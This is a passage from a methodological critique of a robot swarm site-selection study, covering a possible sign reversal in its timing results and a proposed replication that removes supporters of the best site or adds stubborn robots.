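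A more serious possibility is that the signs in the table mean the opposite of what the paper says. Leaf and colleagues read positive entries as meaning that the extended algorithm was faster, by 1,285 to 1,590 steps on the easiest layout with 200 or more robots. Yet the extended algorithm makes robots wait, and Cody and colleagues found that it took nearly twice as long as the core one when the best site was near. The 2023 paper itself describes the study as comparing algorithms that explore more with algorithms that decide faster. If the researchers subtracted the core algorithm's time from the extended one's, in the same order as for power, a positive number means that the extended algorithm was slower.

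Only the original data can settle this, but the reversed reading fits the rest of the evidence better. It would change Leaf and colleagues' conclusion that the extended algorithm is superior in both power and efficiency. With the sign reversed, the core algorithm would reach 50% success sooner in groups of 200 or more, by about 20 to 25 minutes on the easiest layout and 35 to 45 minutes on the easy one. The extended algorithm would still be the only one to reach 50% success on the other two layouts. This would match the trade-off between speed and reliability that the paper describes elsewhere, which superiority on both measures would contradict.

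### Why random removal was a mild test

Suppose 120 robots in a group of 200 favour site A, 40 favour site B and 40 are undecided. If the experimenter removes half of the group at random, about 60, 20 and 20 remain. The recruiting formula depends on the share of robots that support a site, and the shares are about the same. Leaf and Adams give this explanation. It also explains why timing has little effect, since random removal preserves the shares whenever it happens.

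The shares vary by chance, especially in small groups. If 8 of 50 robots favour the best site and half the group disappears, 4 supporters remain on average, but 2 or 3 would not be unusual. In a group of 500 with 80 supporters, about 40 remain, give or take 4. So the test was hardest for the smallest groups, where the results are also the least precise.

Removing robots mainly changes the size of the group, and the baseline already covers different sizes. Halving a group of 400 leaves 200 robots, and the study includes undisturbed groups of 200. A halved group should do at least about as well as one that started at the smaller size, because the missing robots helped it search for sites before they were removed.

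A group may also have more robots than its task needs. In *SubCDM* (Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati, 2025), 100 simulated robots had to decide whether a floor had more black or white tiles. Only a subset took part in the decision, and it grew until its members agreed. The subset was about as accurate as the whole group. In one version, a leader robot set the subset's size and recorded the result, so losing the leader could do more harm than losing dozens of other robots. The groups in the study by Leaf and colleagues had no such leader.

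Leaf and colleagues instead suggest that timing has little effect because a group builds up momentum towards a site early on, and later losses can't stop it. Their results can't distinguish momentum from unchanged shares, but an experiment that removed only supporters of the leading site would. If the group still chose that site after losing half of the site's supporters, that would be evidence of momentum.

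### Running the study again

A new version needs a perturbation that changes the balance of opinion. The simplest is to remove the same number of robots as before, all of them supporters of the best site. This could happen in practice if the best site were dangerous to visit. Another option is to remove every robot in one area. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) reports a test of this kind on simulated agents that arrange themselves in lines. Removing 12 agents from one part of the pattern lowered its quality by 12.7 percentage points, and the remaining agents recovered all but 2.5 of those points.

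Robots that stay in the group and mislead it may do more harm than robots that disappear. Goodrich and colleagues argue that groups must withstand intentional disturbances from their own members as well as accidents. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, provide a way to vary such disturbances. In their model, each time a robot updates its opinion, it has a probability η of using a source other than its peers' true opinions. The source may be a stubborn robot that never changes its mind, a message someone has altered, or the robot's own reading of its surroundings. All three have the same mathematical form, so η can be a common scale of severity. A second number sets how strongly these sources favour the better or the worse option.

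Zakir and colleagues compared two rules for what a robot does when it hears an opinion that differs from its own. Under one, it copies that opinion. Under the other, called cross-inhibition, it first becomes undecided, much as inhibited robots do in the core algorithm. Copying worked well when there were no misleading sources but often led to deadlock when there were, while cross-inhibition remained effective under a wide range of biases. The results of 24 experiments with 50 physical robots closely matched the model. This is encouraging for both algorithms here, but Zakir and colleagues didn't test the extended algorithm's correction for distance. That correction may be a weakness, because a stubborn robot promoting a poor site 400 metres away would recruit 1.6 times as often as one promoting an equally poor site 250 metres away.

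The new study could use the same 16,800 trials as the old one, divided among fewer cells. Two group sizes, such as 100 and 400, would be enough to detect an effect of size. With four layouts, two algorithms and three conditions (the baseline, random removal, and removal of the best site's supporters), there would be 48 cells of 350 trials each. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error on a change from the baseline would shrink from about 16 percentage points to 6. The experimenter could draw the moment of removal at random between 15% and 60% agreement, since timing made little difference before. If the budget allows, a separate experiment could add stubborn robots.

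The researchers should publish which site the group chose along with the time of each decision, so that readers can apply their own definition of a good enough site.
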